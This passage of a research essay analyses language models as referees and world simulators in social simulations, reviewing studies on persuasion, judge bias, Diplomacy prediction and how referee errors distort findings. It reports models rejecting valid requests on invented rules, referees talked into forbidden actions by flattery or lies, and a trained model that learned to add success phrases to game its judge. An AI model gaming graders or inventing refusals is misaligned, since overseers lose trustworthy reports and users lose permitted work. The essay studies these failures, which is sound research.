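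Their test of persuasion was broader than Chen and colleagues' but much smaller. They tried 11 tactics, including begging, flattery, jokes and lies about the rules, with ten prompts for each tactic and 20 attempts per prompt. The referee usually refused the forbidden action, though Llama 3.3 allowed it far more often than Gemma 2. All four models are now old. Nine experienced players also tried the game. Six of them found the checks easy or rather easy to get around, but all nine had at least one action rejected, so a referee can evidently annoy players with needless refusals and still be easy to persuade.

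Models that simulate software are similarly strict when nobody is arguing with them. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), models had to predict how a program would respond to a request, and some rejected valid requests based on rules they had invented. When one request asked to add three wildlife sightings to a database, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected all three for having invalid latitudes, although one was 38.75 degrees, which is valid.

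A referee that responds to reasons fits these results better than one that is lenient towards all requests. A plausible reason gives the referee grounds to approve a request that it might otherwise reject with an invented objection.

### Agreeableness in judge models

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured agreeableness in *Beyond Consensus* by asking 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Human experts had already marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid feedback (53.5 per cent) but accepted less of the valid feedback (83.8 per cent).

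These rates can't be assumed to hold for a referee. Flaws in comments about someone else's code are hard to find, so some judges may have missed the error rather than noticed it and let it pass. In the Call of Cthulhu test, by contrast, the referees mostly ruled correctly under neutral wording, which suggests they could see the danger. Also, only about 7.5 per cent of the code feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted all of it would have been right more than nine times in ten. A referee that accepted everything would be wrong half the time in a game where half the attempts should fail.

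*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) is closer to the referee's situation because it held the quality of the work fixed and changed only the language around it. Adding persuasive phrases to incorrect maths solutions raised their scores, and all 14 judges were susceptible. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including deference to authority and to assertive wording, and found that strong judges were still highly susceptible to several. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) kept the facts the same and varied only how certain the user sounded, which shifted six models' answers. These findings point in the same direction as Chen and colleagues' result. I expect wording to affect referees in some way too, but I can't say how large the effect would be.

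Simply instructing the referee not to be swayed may not solve this. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* found that such instructions helped significantly, while *SWAYed by False Premises* found that they could make the problem worse.

Challenging a judge's verdict can also make it stricter. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged the verdicts of nine leading models on borderline items, such as whether a reply was safe. A single challenge that claimed expert authority changed 21.5 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts and 6.2 per cent of verdicts on a five-point scale, where only moves of two points or more counted. Yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter and five-point verdicts more permissive. Where a correct answer existed, most changes were for the worse. A referee that rules once and moves on doesn't face such challenges, but one that lets players appeal would,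 and one that lets them retry a failed action next turn with a better argument might.

Essay grading is another exception. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which models scored essays lower than human graders did and penalised small errors that people overlooked. Agreeableness therefore seems to depend on the task, and refereeing a negotiation may differ from refereeing a jump. Chen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because human Keepers legitimately disagree about them. These skills matter most in many social simulations, and when a player uses them, the wording is partly the action itself. If a player tries to talk a guard into opening a gate, a better speech should have a better chance, and the referee has to judge how well it would work on the guard without being swayed by it.

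Human referees might not do much better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references swayed human judges as well as models. The Keepers in the Call of Cthulhu study checked the answers but weren't a comparison group, so the study can't show whether a person running the game would have waived fewer rolls.

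## How well referees predict the consequences of actions

A referee that no argument can sway may still be wrong about what happens next. For example, if two players send armies into the same province, the armies should block each other. A referee that lets both in has misjudged how the moves combine, even though it favours neither player.

Most rulings have no right answer to compare them with. For example, nobody knows whether the mayor's brother would have passed on a hint that the audit had found something. Researchers can check a model's predictions only where a rules engine computes the true result or a record shows what happened, so the evidence comes from board games, betting markets, text games and business software. The models in these tests were predicting outcomes rather than refereeing, but a Concordia game master makes the same kind of prediction each time it rules.

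### Two prediction tasks

Most of these tests have a single actor. The exception is *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture territories called supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. The game has no dice, so a program can compute the next board from the current one and the players' orders. Ni and colleagues replayed 33,279 recorded games between people and kept the 99.7 per cent that their engine reproduced exactly.

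On Polymarket, people trade shares in future events, and a share's price can be read as the chance that the event happens. The model has to predict what the price will be an hour later. No engine can compute this price, because it also depends on traders' beliefs and on unfilled offers that the record doesn't show, so the model's prediction can only be compared with the recorded price.

Ni and colleagues set two tasks in each world. In the joint task, the model sees the current state and every actor's next moves. In the single-actor task, it sees the moves of only one actor. An equation links them:

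P(O | H, Aᵢ) = Σ P(A₋ᵢ | H, Aᵢ) × P(O | H, Aᵢ, A₋ᵢ)

H is the record so far, Aᵢ is the known actor's moves, A₋ᵢ is everyone else's moves, and O is what the model has to predict. The sum runs over every set of moves the others might make. The first factor is the chance that they make a particular set, and the second is the chance of O once all the moves are known. The joint task tests only the second factor, while the single-actor task tests both.

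Suppose an army will get into a province unless a rival fleet comes, and the fleet has a 30 per cent chance of coming. The army then has a 70 per cent chance of getting in. A model that applies the rules perfectly but predicts that the fleet will stay in port will put the army's chance at 100 per cent.

Refereeing combines the two tasks. The referee usually sees every action the players submit, as in the joint task, but it has to invent what everyone else does, as in the single-actor task. If Alice and Bob are rival candidates for mayor, the referee reads both of their plans but has to make up how the voters, the newspaper and the police act. In many social simulations, these other people outnumber the players.

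### Predicting the next board

The table shows how often each method predicted the whole next board correctly. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna are OpenAI models that received only a prompt. Qwen3-8B is a much smaller open model that Ni and colleagues trained on recorded games.

| Method | All orders given | All orders given, phases where orders interact | One player's orders given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
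| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 10.1% | 7.5% |
| Assume every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 training examples | 65.1% | 30.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 training examples | 93.8% | 87.7% | 24.4% |

When given all the orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the results less accurately than a crude rule that assumes every order succeeds. The rule's advantage comes from the phases where players withdraw beaten units or add new ones, because those orders rarely conflict. In these phases, the rule was right 98.2 per cent of the time and GPT-6-Sol 71.4 per cent. In the movement phases, where orders do interact, GPT-6-Sol was right about twice as often as the rule. It evidently has some ability to predict how moves combine, but it still got nine out of ten of these boards wrong.

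Exact match is a harsh measure because a single misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong. Ni and colleagues also measured F1, which counts each correctly placed unit, and GPT-6-Sol scored 96.3 out of 100. Copying the old board unchanged would score 81.5, so part of that score comes from units that didn't change. A referee with this record would describe most of the world correctly and get a few details wrong, presumably often the ones that players were fighting over.

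The test was also hard for the GPT-6 models because they ran at low reasoning effort and had to recall which provinces border each other, as the prompt contained no map. Adding the three previous phases to the prompt raised GPT-6-Sol's score from 40.5 to 53.3 per cent overall, and from 10.1 to 18.8 per cent where orders interact. A referee with a map and more reasoning effort might score higher still.

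### Guessing what everyone else does

Given only one player's orders, GPT-6-Sol did about as well as simply assuming that those orders succeed and everyone else stands still. In the movement phases, every model got less than 2 per cent of the boards right, however much training it had.

Some of this failure is unavoidable, since nobody could predict the exact secret orders of six other people. DipNet, a program trained on far more human games to imitate how people play, guessed 45.9 per cent of the other players' individual orders correctly. But when the rules engine applied its guesses, only 0.1 per cent of the resulting movement boards were correct. The share of orders guessed correctly is therefore a fairer measure. GPT-6-Sol guessed 20.7 per cent, slightly below the 22.6 per cent from always guessing the most common order for each unit, and DipNet's result shows that a model could do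 much better.

Ni and colleagues then separated the two factors in the equation. When they asked GPT-6-Sol to write out the other players' orders before predicting the board, its exact-match score rose from 7.5 to 11.9 per cent. When they gave those guessed orders to the rules engine, the score rose to 17.1 per cent. GPT-6-Sol was therefore guessing the wrong orders and also misjudging what would follow from the orders it guessed.

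Reading the players' conversations hardly helped. In games with negotiation, GPT-6-Sol scored 8.9 per cent without the messages, 10.2 per cent with their text blanked out, and 11.1 per cent with the full messages, so the text itself added about one percentage point.

On Polymarket, models predicted whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise. GPT-6-Sol was right 54.6 per cent of the time when given all the orders and 48.5 per cent when given only one trader's orders. LightGBM, a conventional statistical method trained on past trades, reached 68.8 and 61.4 per cent in the same two conditions. The prompted models also predicted no change too often, and this error grew as the period lengthened from five minutes to a day. If referees have the same bias, a simulation that skips ahead six months may show too little change.

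The missing actors matter more when they, rather than the player, drive the result. Knowing the other traders' orders made a small trained model about 22 percentage points more accurate when the trader in question did nothing, but only about one point more accurate when that trader placed a large order. A referee's guesses about the missing actors probably matter more when the players wait to see how the world reacts than when a player does something big.

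### Errors that build up

Ni and colleagues tested how errors carry over from one turn to the next by having models predict five steps in a row from their own previous predictions. When given every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol had an F1 score of 83.4 at the fifth step, compared with 96.4 when it received the true board at each step. It predicted the whole fifth board correctly in 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 57.2 per cent when it received the true boards. When given only one player's orders, its F1 score was 53.9, compared with 86.6 with the true boards.

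A social simulation has no true board to give the referee. The referee's drift may be less severe than in this test, however, because the test's orders came from the recorded games. Those orders fitted the true board and might make no sense on the predicted one. Live players would respond to the world as the referee describes it, so their actions would fit that world better. This might also make the drift harder to notice.

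### Effects that aren't there

Researchers often run a simulation twice with one thing changed and attribute any difference in the results to the change. Ni and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions support this kind of comparison. They had both the engine and the model compute the next board from the original orders, and again with only one player's orders changed.

In cases where the new orders made no difference to the true board, GPT-6-Sol still predicted a difference 40.4 per cent of the time when it was given one player's orders, and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was given every player's orders. By contrast, the trained Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 59.6 to 29.4 per cent when it was given every player's orders.

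GPT-6-Sol often makes different predictions when given the same prompt. Ni and colleagues sent it 17 groups of identical prompts at temperature 0, and it predicted the same changes every time in only three. Some of the false effects it predicts are therefore the same kind of noise that Epstein measured in referees, and a researcher could average them out over many runs. The experiment doesn't show how much error would remain.

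### Plans that work only inside the model

An optimistic referee makes plans look better than they are. To measure this, Ni and colleagues had DipNet play ten phases from each of 500 starting positions, once in the real game and once in a world predicted by the language model. They then replayed the orders from the predicted world in the real game. They counted a game as a success if the player finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

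*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on two single-player text games, ALFWorld (set in a household) and SciWorld (set in a science laboratory). A plainly prompted model served as the simulator.

| Test | Success in the predicted world | Same actions replayed in the real game | Success when playing the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol sees one player's orders | 83.6% | 39.8% | 65.0% |
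| Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol sees all orders | 41.0% | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 92.5% | 45% | 85% |

The fall from 83.6 to 39.8 per cent overstates how much easier the model's predicted world was than the real one, because in the replay the opponents could respond to the real board while the player had to use orders written for a different one. Comparing 83.6 with 65.0 per cent is fairer, since the player could adapt in both cases. The predicted world was still easier by almost 19 points. Even after training on 20,000 examples, Qwen3-8B produced a world that was about as easy (82.8 per cent).

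This optimism disappeared when GPT-6-Sol saw everyone's orders. (The 41.0 per cent is a little hard to interpret, because games where the model produced an impossible board also counted as failures.) The model seems to be too generous mainly when it has to invent the opposition. A referee may likewise handle two rival players reasonably well but make voters too easy for both to win over.

In ALFWorld, the success rate in the predicted world was within four points of the true one, yet only 3 per cent of the plans that succeeded there also worked in the real game. Long and colleagues describe a player that tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the real game doesn't support (it expects "move"). The simulator accepted the command, as a human referee would, described the box as placed, and stayed consistent with that afterwards. The player therefore completed a task that it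 would have failed in the real game. If many of the failures were like this, the 3 per cent reflects the game's vocabulary more than the simulator's ability to predict what happens in a household.

Long and colleagues also built a simulator that retrieves records of past play and tracks the current state. On ALFWorld, players succeeded 88 per cent of the time in the simulator and 85 per cent when their actions were replayed in the real environment. On SciWorld the figures were 87.5 and 60 per cent, so plans there still succeeded much more often in the simulator than in the real environment.

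Players can also exploit a simulator's mistakes without meaning to. In another test by Ni and colleagues, a player used a trained model to choose the best of several possible moves. The model was given only that player's orders. When the player had more moves to choose from, the predicted gain rose but the real gain didn't, because the player increasingly picked moves that the model overrated.

### Whether an action happens at all

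A referee must determine whether an action is possible before it can predict the consequences. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this in the game ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" for an impossible command. Chen and Chen collected 1,590 moments from the game, paired each with four commands, one of them impossible, and had three open models predict the game's replies.

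Llama-3.1-8B predicted that 86 per cent of the impossible commands would work, compared with 25 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and 27 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. The commands were bare instructions, such as taking a mug from a countertop, so persuasive wording can't explain the errors. Llama mostly described the command's intended result. When a player tried to move an object it wasn't holding, Llama predicted success 95 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the other two models.

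Some of these errors are harmless. Gemma almost always described an arrival when the player tried to go where it already was, and by the published counts this accounts for nearly half of its mistakes. But the two larger models were also least reliable where a prediction would have been most useful. They spotted more than 80 per cent of the impossible commands that they already rated as the worst option, and only about 62 per cent of the rest. (Asking the models to check an action's requirements first reduced the errors, but introduced some new ones.)

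All three models are small by current standards. The models in the Call of Cthulhu test were mostly larger, and they seldom waived required rolls under neutral wording. But noticing that an action is risky is a different task from noticing that it is impossible.

### The right announcement and the wrong world

A referee must tell the players what happened and update the world to match. *EnvSimBench*, which supplied the earlier example of models rejecting valid wildlife sightings, scores these two jobs separately. Its 400 cases come from 167 simulated software systems for tasks such as equipment hire and password checks. Each model receives the system's full state, a request and the code that handles the request, then predicts the program's reply and every change to the stored data.

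The seven models predicted the stored data correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the request should change nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it should change something. The high scores are weak evidence of skill, because a model that always predicted no change would score 100 per cent on those cases. It would score 25 per cent on the whole test, not far below the models' actual range of 32.5 to 42.3 per cent.

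Accuracy fell quickly as more items had to change. On a larger set of cases, the models were right 53 to 81 per cent of the time when one item should change, 22 to 39 per cent when two should, and 1 to 6 per cent when five should. Letting the models reason first barely helped. Some cases were impossible to get right because the program recorded the exact time it ran, but such values appeared in only 23 to 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes.

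The replies were much more accurate than the data. For four of the seven models, the reply was word-perfect in at least half of the failures with three or more changes. In one case, returning a piece of equipment should have updated four fields and added a log entry, but five of the six models whose answers are described left out the log entry.

This may be a serious problem for simulations, because people usually read the referee's announcements and not its records. A referee might correctly announce that Bob has returned the van but fail to record that the van is now low on fuel. Nobody would notice the error before another player tried to drive the van, and they might not notice it then either.

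Language models may be especially likely to miss changes that no player caused. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang et al., 2024) separated changes caused by a player's action from changes the game made by itself. Ni and colleagues report that GPT-4 was much less accurate on the second kind. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this weakness resembles the trouble that newer models have with actors they can't see.

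### What training can fix

Ni and colleagues' trained models are the best evidence that these errors aren't inherent to language models. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 87.7 per cent of the boards where orders interact, compared with 10.1 per cent for GPT-6-Sol, a far more capable model overall. A model can evidently learn how moves combine from enough correct results. But the same training hardly improved Qwen3-8B's predictions when it was given only one player's orders.

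Other tests show smaller gains. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than ten million records of AI agents using terminals, websites, phones and other systems. On 2,170 test cases, a judge model scored each prediction out of 100 against the system's real output. Training raised the smaller model's score from 47.73 to 56.39 and the larger one's from 54.74 to 58.71, just above GPT-5.4's 58.25. In *EnvSimBench*, a trained model with only 4 billion parameters got 45.3 per cent of cases right, slightly more than the best of the seven large models.

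Some of this skill transfers from one domain to another. When the Qwen Team used only terminal sessions in the final stage of a model's training, the model's predictions for web searches and programming tools also improved by more than 11 points. It is less clear whether training on software would help a referee predict how voters react to a smear. Training on smears would require thousands of records with known outcomes, and having those records might make the simulation unnecessary.

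Training can also teach a model to raise its score without predicting better. A judge model scored most of the predictions during the Qwen Team's training, and the model being trained learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores. The team countered this partly with automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence. A referee trained on a judge model's scores might similarly learn to report that actions succeeded.

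### Expectations borrowed from stories

A referee's prior is what it would predict without the details of the case. *EnvSimBench* contains examples of priors overriding facts in the prompt. In one, a task was stored as in progress and the request was to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error saying the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned one about an unfinished prerequisite task that didn't exist, and MiniMax-M2.7 returned one saying the task couldn't be found. Real task software often produces such errors, but nothing in this case should have caused one.

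A referee that narrates events may have learned similar expectations from fiction, in which desperate plans tend to work at the last moment and betrayals tend to be discovered. A preference for happy endings would make most players succeed too often. A preference for dramatic turns would make risky plans succeed too often and safe plans fail too often, perhaps without changing the total number of successes. If the referee rewarded virtue, honest players would do better than dishonest ones for reasons unrelated to their plans, which would be differential leniency.

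There is some evidence of wishful prediction, though it concerns finding objects rather than endings. When Chen and Chen let Qwen3.8-27B predict the result of each move before choosing one, it predicted finding the object it was looking for in 24 per cent of the visits to new places that it considered. When it followed one of these predictions, the object was there 32 per cent of the time, twice the rate of its ordinary searches. So the predictions reflected some knowledge of where things are kept, but about two thirds of the predictions it followed were wrong.

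The easy victories in Diplomacy may have happened because the model imagined opponents who did too little. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for happy endings, and it would also explain why the model's optimism disappeared once it could see the opponents' orders.

None of the referee experiments described so far tested for story priors. Epstein didn't vary how dramatic or virtuous an action was, and the Call of Cthulhu study varied the player's argument but not the motive. The closest example is the sexist ruling in Berlaimont and colleagues' study, but it is a single ruling and reflects a stereotype about characters. A simple, direct test would have a thief pick the same lock with the same skill and die roll, once to steal medicine for a sick child and once to steal it for resale. The motive has no effect on the lock, so any consistent difference between the rulings would come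 from the referee.

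## How wrong rulings become wrong findings

Researchers usually report findings drawn from many rulings. For example, they may report that players who talked first succeeded more often than players who didn't, or that a treaty held in most runs. A few wrong rulings may leave such a finding unchanged, or they may be the only reason it appears. This depends mainly on whether the referee makes the same errors in all the conditions the researcher compares.

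### The arithmetic of a comparison

Suppose an action "deserves" to succeed if a perfect referee, using the same die roll, would let it succeed. In one condition of an experiment, a share p of the actions deserve to succeed. The real referee passes a deserving action with probability s and an undeserving one with probability f. The researcher then sees this success rate:

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

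A perfect referee has s = 1 and f = 0, so the observed success rate equals p, the share of actions that deserve to succeed. A more realistic referee might pass 95 per cent of deserving actions (s = 0.95) and 15 per cent of undeserving ones (f = 0.15). If half of the actions in condition 1 deserve to succeed, the researcher sees a success rate of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. If 30 per cent deserve to succeed in condition 2, the researcher sees 39 per cent. The true gap between the conditions is 20 points, but the observed gap is 16.

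Now suppose that players in condition 1 write better arguments, and the referee passes 35 per cent of their undeserving actions instead of 15.

| Case | p in conditions 1 and 2 | f in conditions 1 and 2 | Observed success | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 55% and 39% | 20 points | 16 points |
| More lenient in condition 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.35 and 0.15 | 65% and 39% | 20 points | 26 points |
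| More lenient in condition 1, no true difference | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.35 and 0.15 | 53% and 39% | 0 points | 14 points |

In the last row the two groups of players are equally good, and the referee creates the whole gap. Subtracting one observed rate from the other and rearranging shows where the points come from:

observed gap = (s − f₂)·(p₁ − p₂) + (f₁ − f₂)·(1 − p₁)

The first term is the true gap, which shrinks here to 80 per cent of its size. The second term is the false gap from uneven leniency, worth 10 points in the middle row and 14 in the last. The false gap grows with the share of actions in condition 1 that should fail, so uneven leniency distorts results most when the task is hard. Uneven leniency can also make the weaker group appear stronger. If 30 per cent of actions should succeed in condition 1 and 40 per cent in condition 2, the same referee produces rates of 53 and 47 per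 cent.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for judge models and point out that a judge with fixed error rates overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The referee in the first row switches from overstating to understating at a success rate of 75 per cent, so it would look lenient in a hard game and harsh in an easy one.

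Epidemiologists call equal errors non-differential misclassification. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage in two case studies that classified patients by whether they responded to a treatment. A gap that survives these errors is therefore probably real, as long as s and f are the same in both conditions.

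*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which judge models reversed the order of two models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. In maths, the two models were practically tied, but the judges put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. The judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's biology answers than in Qwen's.

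If s and f are known, p can be calculated as (observed rate − f) / (s − f). This correction works only with separate error rates for each condition. If a researcher measured f in condition 2 and used it for both, the 26-point gap in the table would grow to 32.5 points instead of falling to 20. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a correction with shared error rates moved Gemma from 12.7 and 11.5 points behind to 33.0 and 21.8.

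### What wording alone could do

The Call of Cthulhu study gives values of f for different wordings. If every action with a waived roll succeeds, f is the share of required rolls waived. Deserving actions always pass, so s is 1.

Suppose every action has a 40 per cent chance of success on the die, and the referee turns failures into successes at the rates Chen and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, 8.33 per cent for plain statements and 43.14 per cent for irrelevant reasons. Players who write plainly would succeed 0.40 + 0.0833 × 0.60, or 45 per cent of the time. Players who add irrelevant reasons would succeed 66 per cent of the time. If an experiment gave half of the players time to plan, and planning led them to write such reasons, the researcher could report that planning raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, even though the plans were no better.

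This is an illustration, not a measured result. It counts every waived roll as a success and assumes that all the planners write irrelevant reasons and none of the others do. If only a quarter of the planners did, the gap would be about 5 points. If the die gave an 80 per cent chance of success, the gap would be 7 points even if all the planners did, because fewer actions would fail without a waiver.

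GPT-5.4 is the worst case. With the average waiver rates of the 22 models in the study, the success rates would be 42 and 50 per cent, a gap that is still as large as many effects social scientists would find interesting. With DeepSeek-V3.2's waiver rates, they would be 40 and 42 per cent.

### How a ruling affects later play

The formula treats each action as independent. In a running simulation, a ruling also enters the referee's memory and affects what the players see and do next.

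Suppose Alice and Bob are running for mayor, and the referee wrongly rules that Alice has won the local newspaper's endorsement. Bob reads about it and spends his money on leaflets instead of a public debate. Alice mentions the endorsement to donors, and the referee, which has the endorsement in its memory, counts it in her favour. Even if every later ruling is correct given the record, Alice may win because of that first error.

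Researchers have measured parts of this loop, including how past decisions influence new ones, mostly in tasks other than refereeing. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under a written policy. With each request, they showed the model three nearly identical requests and the decisions made on them.

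One guest requested a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries when given no past cases, in none when given three weaker complaints marked as denied, and in all six when the same complaints were marked as approved. Across all the requests, changing the marks from denied to approved raised its approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

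A referee with this habit would turn one lenient ruling into several. Yao and colleagues did not detect the habit in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, but smaller models from the same two companies did show it. The habit also depends on how closely past requests resemble the current one. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Past rulings may therefore matter most when players repeat an action or copy one another.

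Past cases without decisions had the opposite effect. In all six Claude and GPT models, the new request was 13 to 41 points less likely to succeed after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience next to having no water. So a strong action by one player might make the next player's reasonable action look weak.

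A failed attempt may also count against a second one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight judge models scored 20 fixed texts. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had scored below the pass mark. The researchers chose that earlier score at random. The note lowered the pass rate by 22.3 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14.4 points for GPT-4.1, but two Llama models showed no clear change. Because the note mentioned both the revision and the score, the experiment can't show which of them caused the drop. Both would be present when a player retries a failed action.

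Ni and colleagues saw errors accumulate over five steps of Diplomacy even though the orders came from recorded games. Live players' reactions could increase or reduce these errors. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how players change the size of a disturbance over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Fixed payoffs determined the scores, so no referee model was involved.

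Ye and colleagues changed only the format of a player's character description. Against four fixed strategies, this changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 points on average. In live play between two GPT-5.2 players, the rate fell by 75 points, from 98 to 23 per cent. The format also had a larger effect in live play on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 9 points smaller. The new format seems to have applied to both live players, which may partly explain the larger effects. A researcher who knows a referee's error rate therefore can't assume that live play will magnify or reduce the effect of those errors.

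Early events can also decide the outcome of a whole run. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), agents chose songs to recommend from a list of 48, in separate worlds of 720 agents each. In worlds that showed how many recommendations each song already had, 12 of the 13 models tested gave the same result: the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did. When the list also put the most popular songs at the top, this held for all 13 models.

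If players can see what has worked for others, a few early rulings might have a similar effect, even when they contain random errors that would normally average out. Hundreds of players who copy one lucky success provide little more evidence than the first player did. Averaging out the errors would then require more runs, since adding players to the same run wouldn't help much.

### Why Epstein kept each game on its course

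Epstein avoided this feedback by keeping the players' actions fixed. This makes single rulings comparable but leaves the referee's effect on a whole game unmeasured. He argues that comparing whole games would give a larger estimate that is harder to interpret, because the players' actions would differ as well as the rulings.

Whole games are a poor way to study single rulings, but a researcher could still assign referees at random to many live games and compare how the games end. This wouldn't reveal which ruling mattered, though it would show whether changing the referee changes the conclusion, which is what most readers of a simulation study need to know.

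### Four findings and the rulings behind them

Epstein did check whether the changed rulings would have altered the exercise's published findings, still with every action fixed. Each finding is the number of games, out of nine, in which a particular event occurred:

- Access granted: the lab lets outside investigators examine a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house.
- Condition adopted: a condition on the release of future AI agents comes into force.
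- Weakness named: the investigators name a weakness that they share with the sceptics, which is that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted.
- Successor resumed: the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work.

Access and the condition depend on a resource that builds up over many actions until it crosses a threshold. Each of the other two events depends on one particular action succeeding. Epstein applied each referee's rulings to the logged actions, added up their effects, and recounted the events. He first checked that this method reproduced every resource total in the original nine games.

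| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games with the event, rulebook | Referees that changed the count on their first run | Repeat runs that changed the count again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition adopted | 190 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Access granted | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Successor resumed | 15 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Weakness named | 11 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

(The six referees are five single-model set-ups and the panel of four models. Epstein repeated four of the single-model set-ups.)

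The finding about successors is the least reliable. On their first runs, four referees raised its count from 6 games to 7, 8, 8 and 9, and none lowered it. Much of this apparent difference between the model referees and the rulebook was the referees' own inconsistency. On the repeat runs, both Gemini referees and one Opus referee produced lower counts than before, and the other Opus referee produced a higher one. There were only fifteen rulings across nine games, so a single changed ruling can decide whether the event happens.

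Most of the other changes were small. The counts for access and for the named weakness never changed by more than one game, too little to reverse either conclusion. The condition held in all nine games on every referee's first run and in eight on one repeat, in which Gemini ruled freely.

Epstein therefore proposes that researchers count the rulings behind a finding before they ask how good the referee is. The rule is easy to apply because the logs already contain the rulings, but the evidence for it is thin. The finding with 11 rulings changed under fewer referees than the one with 15, and under no more than the one with 76. Epstein did not choose any cells of the comparison in advance and offers the rule as a hypothesis.

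### When many rulings are no protection

The rule works when errors cancel out. Suppose a referee changes 10 per cent of the rulings behind a finding, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt the player. With N rulings, the success rate typically moves by about √(0.1/N). That is 8 percentage points for 15 rulings, 2.3 points for 190 and 0.7 points for 1,900.

If the referee instead only changes failures to successes, changing 10 per cent of the rulings raises the success rate by 10 percentage points at all of these sizes. According to EFSA's guidance, systematic errors would be present "even in an infinitely large study". A constant bias can therefore overturn a finding based on hundreds of rulings if the finding depends on crossing a threshold and the result is close to it. Epstein makes an exception for this case.

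The replay did show tilts of a relevant size. Compared with the rulebook, the success rate was about 5 percentage points lower when Gemini ruled freely and about 4 points higher when Opus ruled freely on bare requests. Only one run lost a game from the finding with 190 rulings, and it was a repeat by the free Gemini referee. This fits the explanation, but one game isn't enough to confirm it.

A referee bias that is the same in every condition mostly doesn't distort comparisons between conditions, but leniency that varies between them does. The false 14-point gap in the table of worked cases would be about twice its standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) with 100 independent actions in each condition, and more than six times with 1,000.

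Text labelling offers some evidence that a large number of judgements doesn't protect a conclusion from errors in them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for social science texts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Missing a real effect was more common than inventing one, as one would expect if errors often shrink measured differences. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the true result lay to the threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, the error rate approached 70 per cent.

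A researcher should therefore also count how many rulings would have to change in the same direction before the finding fails. A finding based on 190 rulings could fail after one change if it only just crosses its threshold. Epstein partly checked for this. He set the threshold for access and for the condition at 60, then repeated the count with every threshold from 57 to 61, and no result changed under any referee's first run. Few of those games can have finished close to the threshold, which may partly explain why the condition survived so well.

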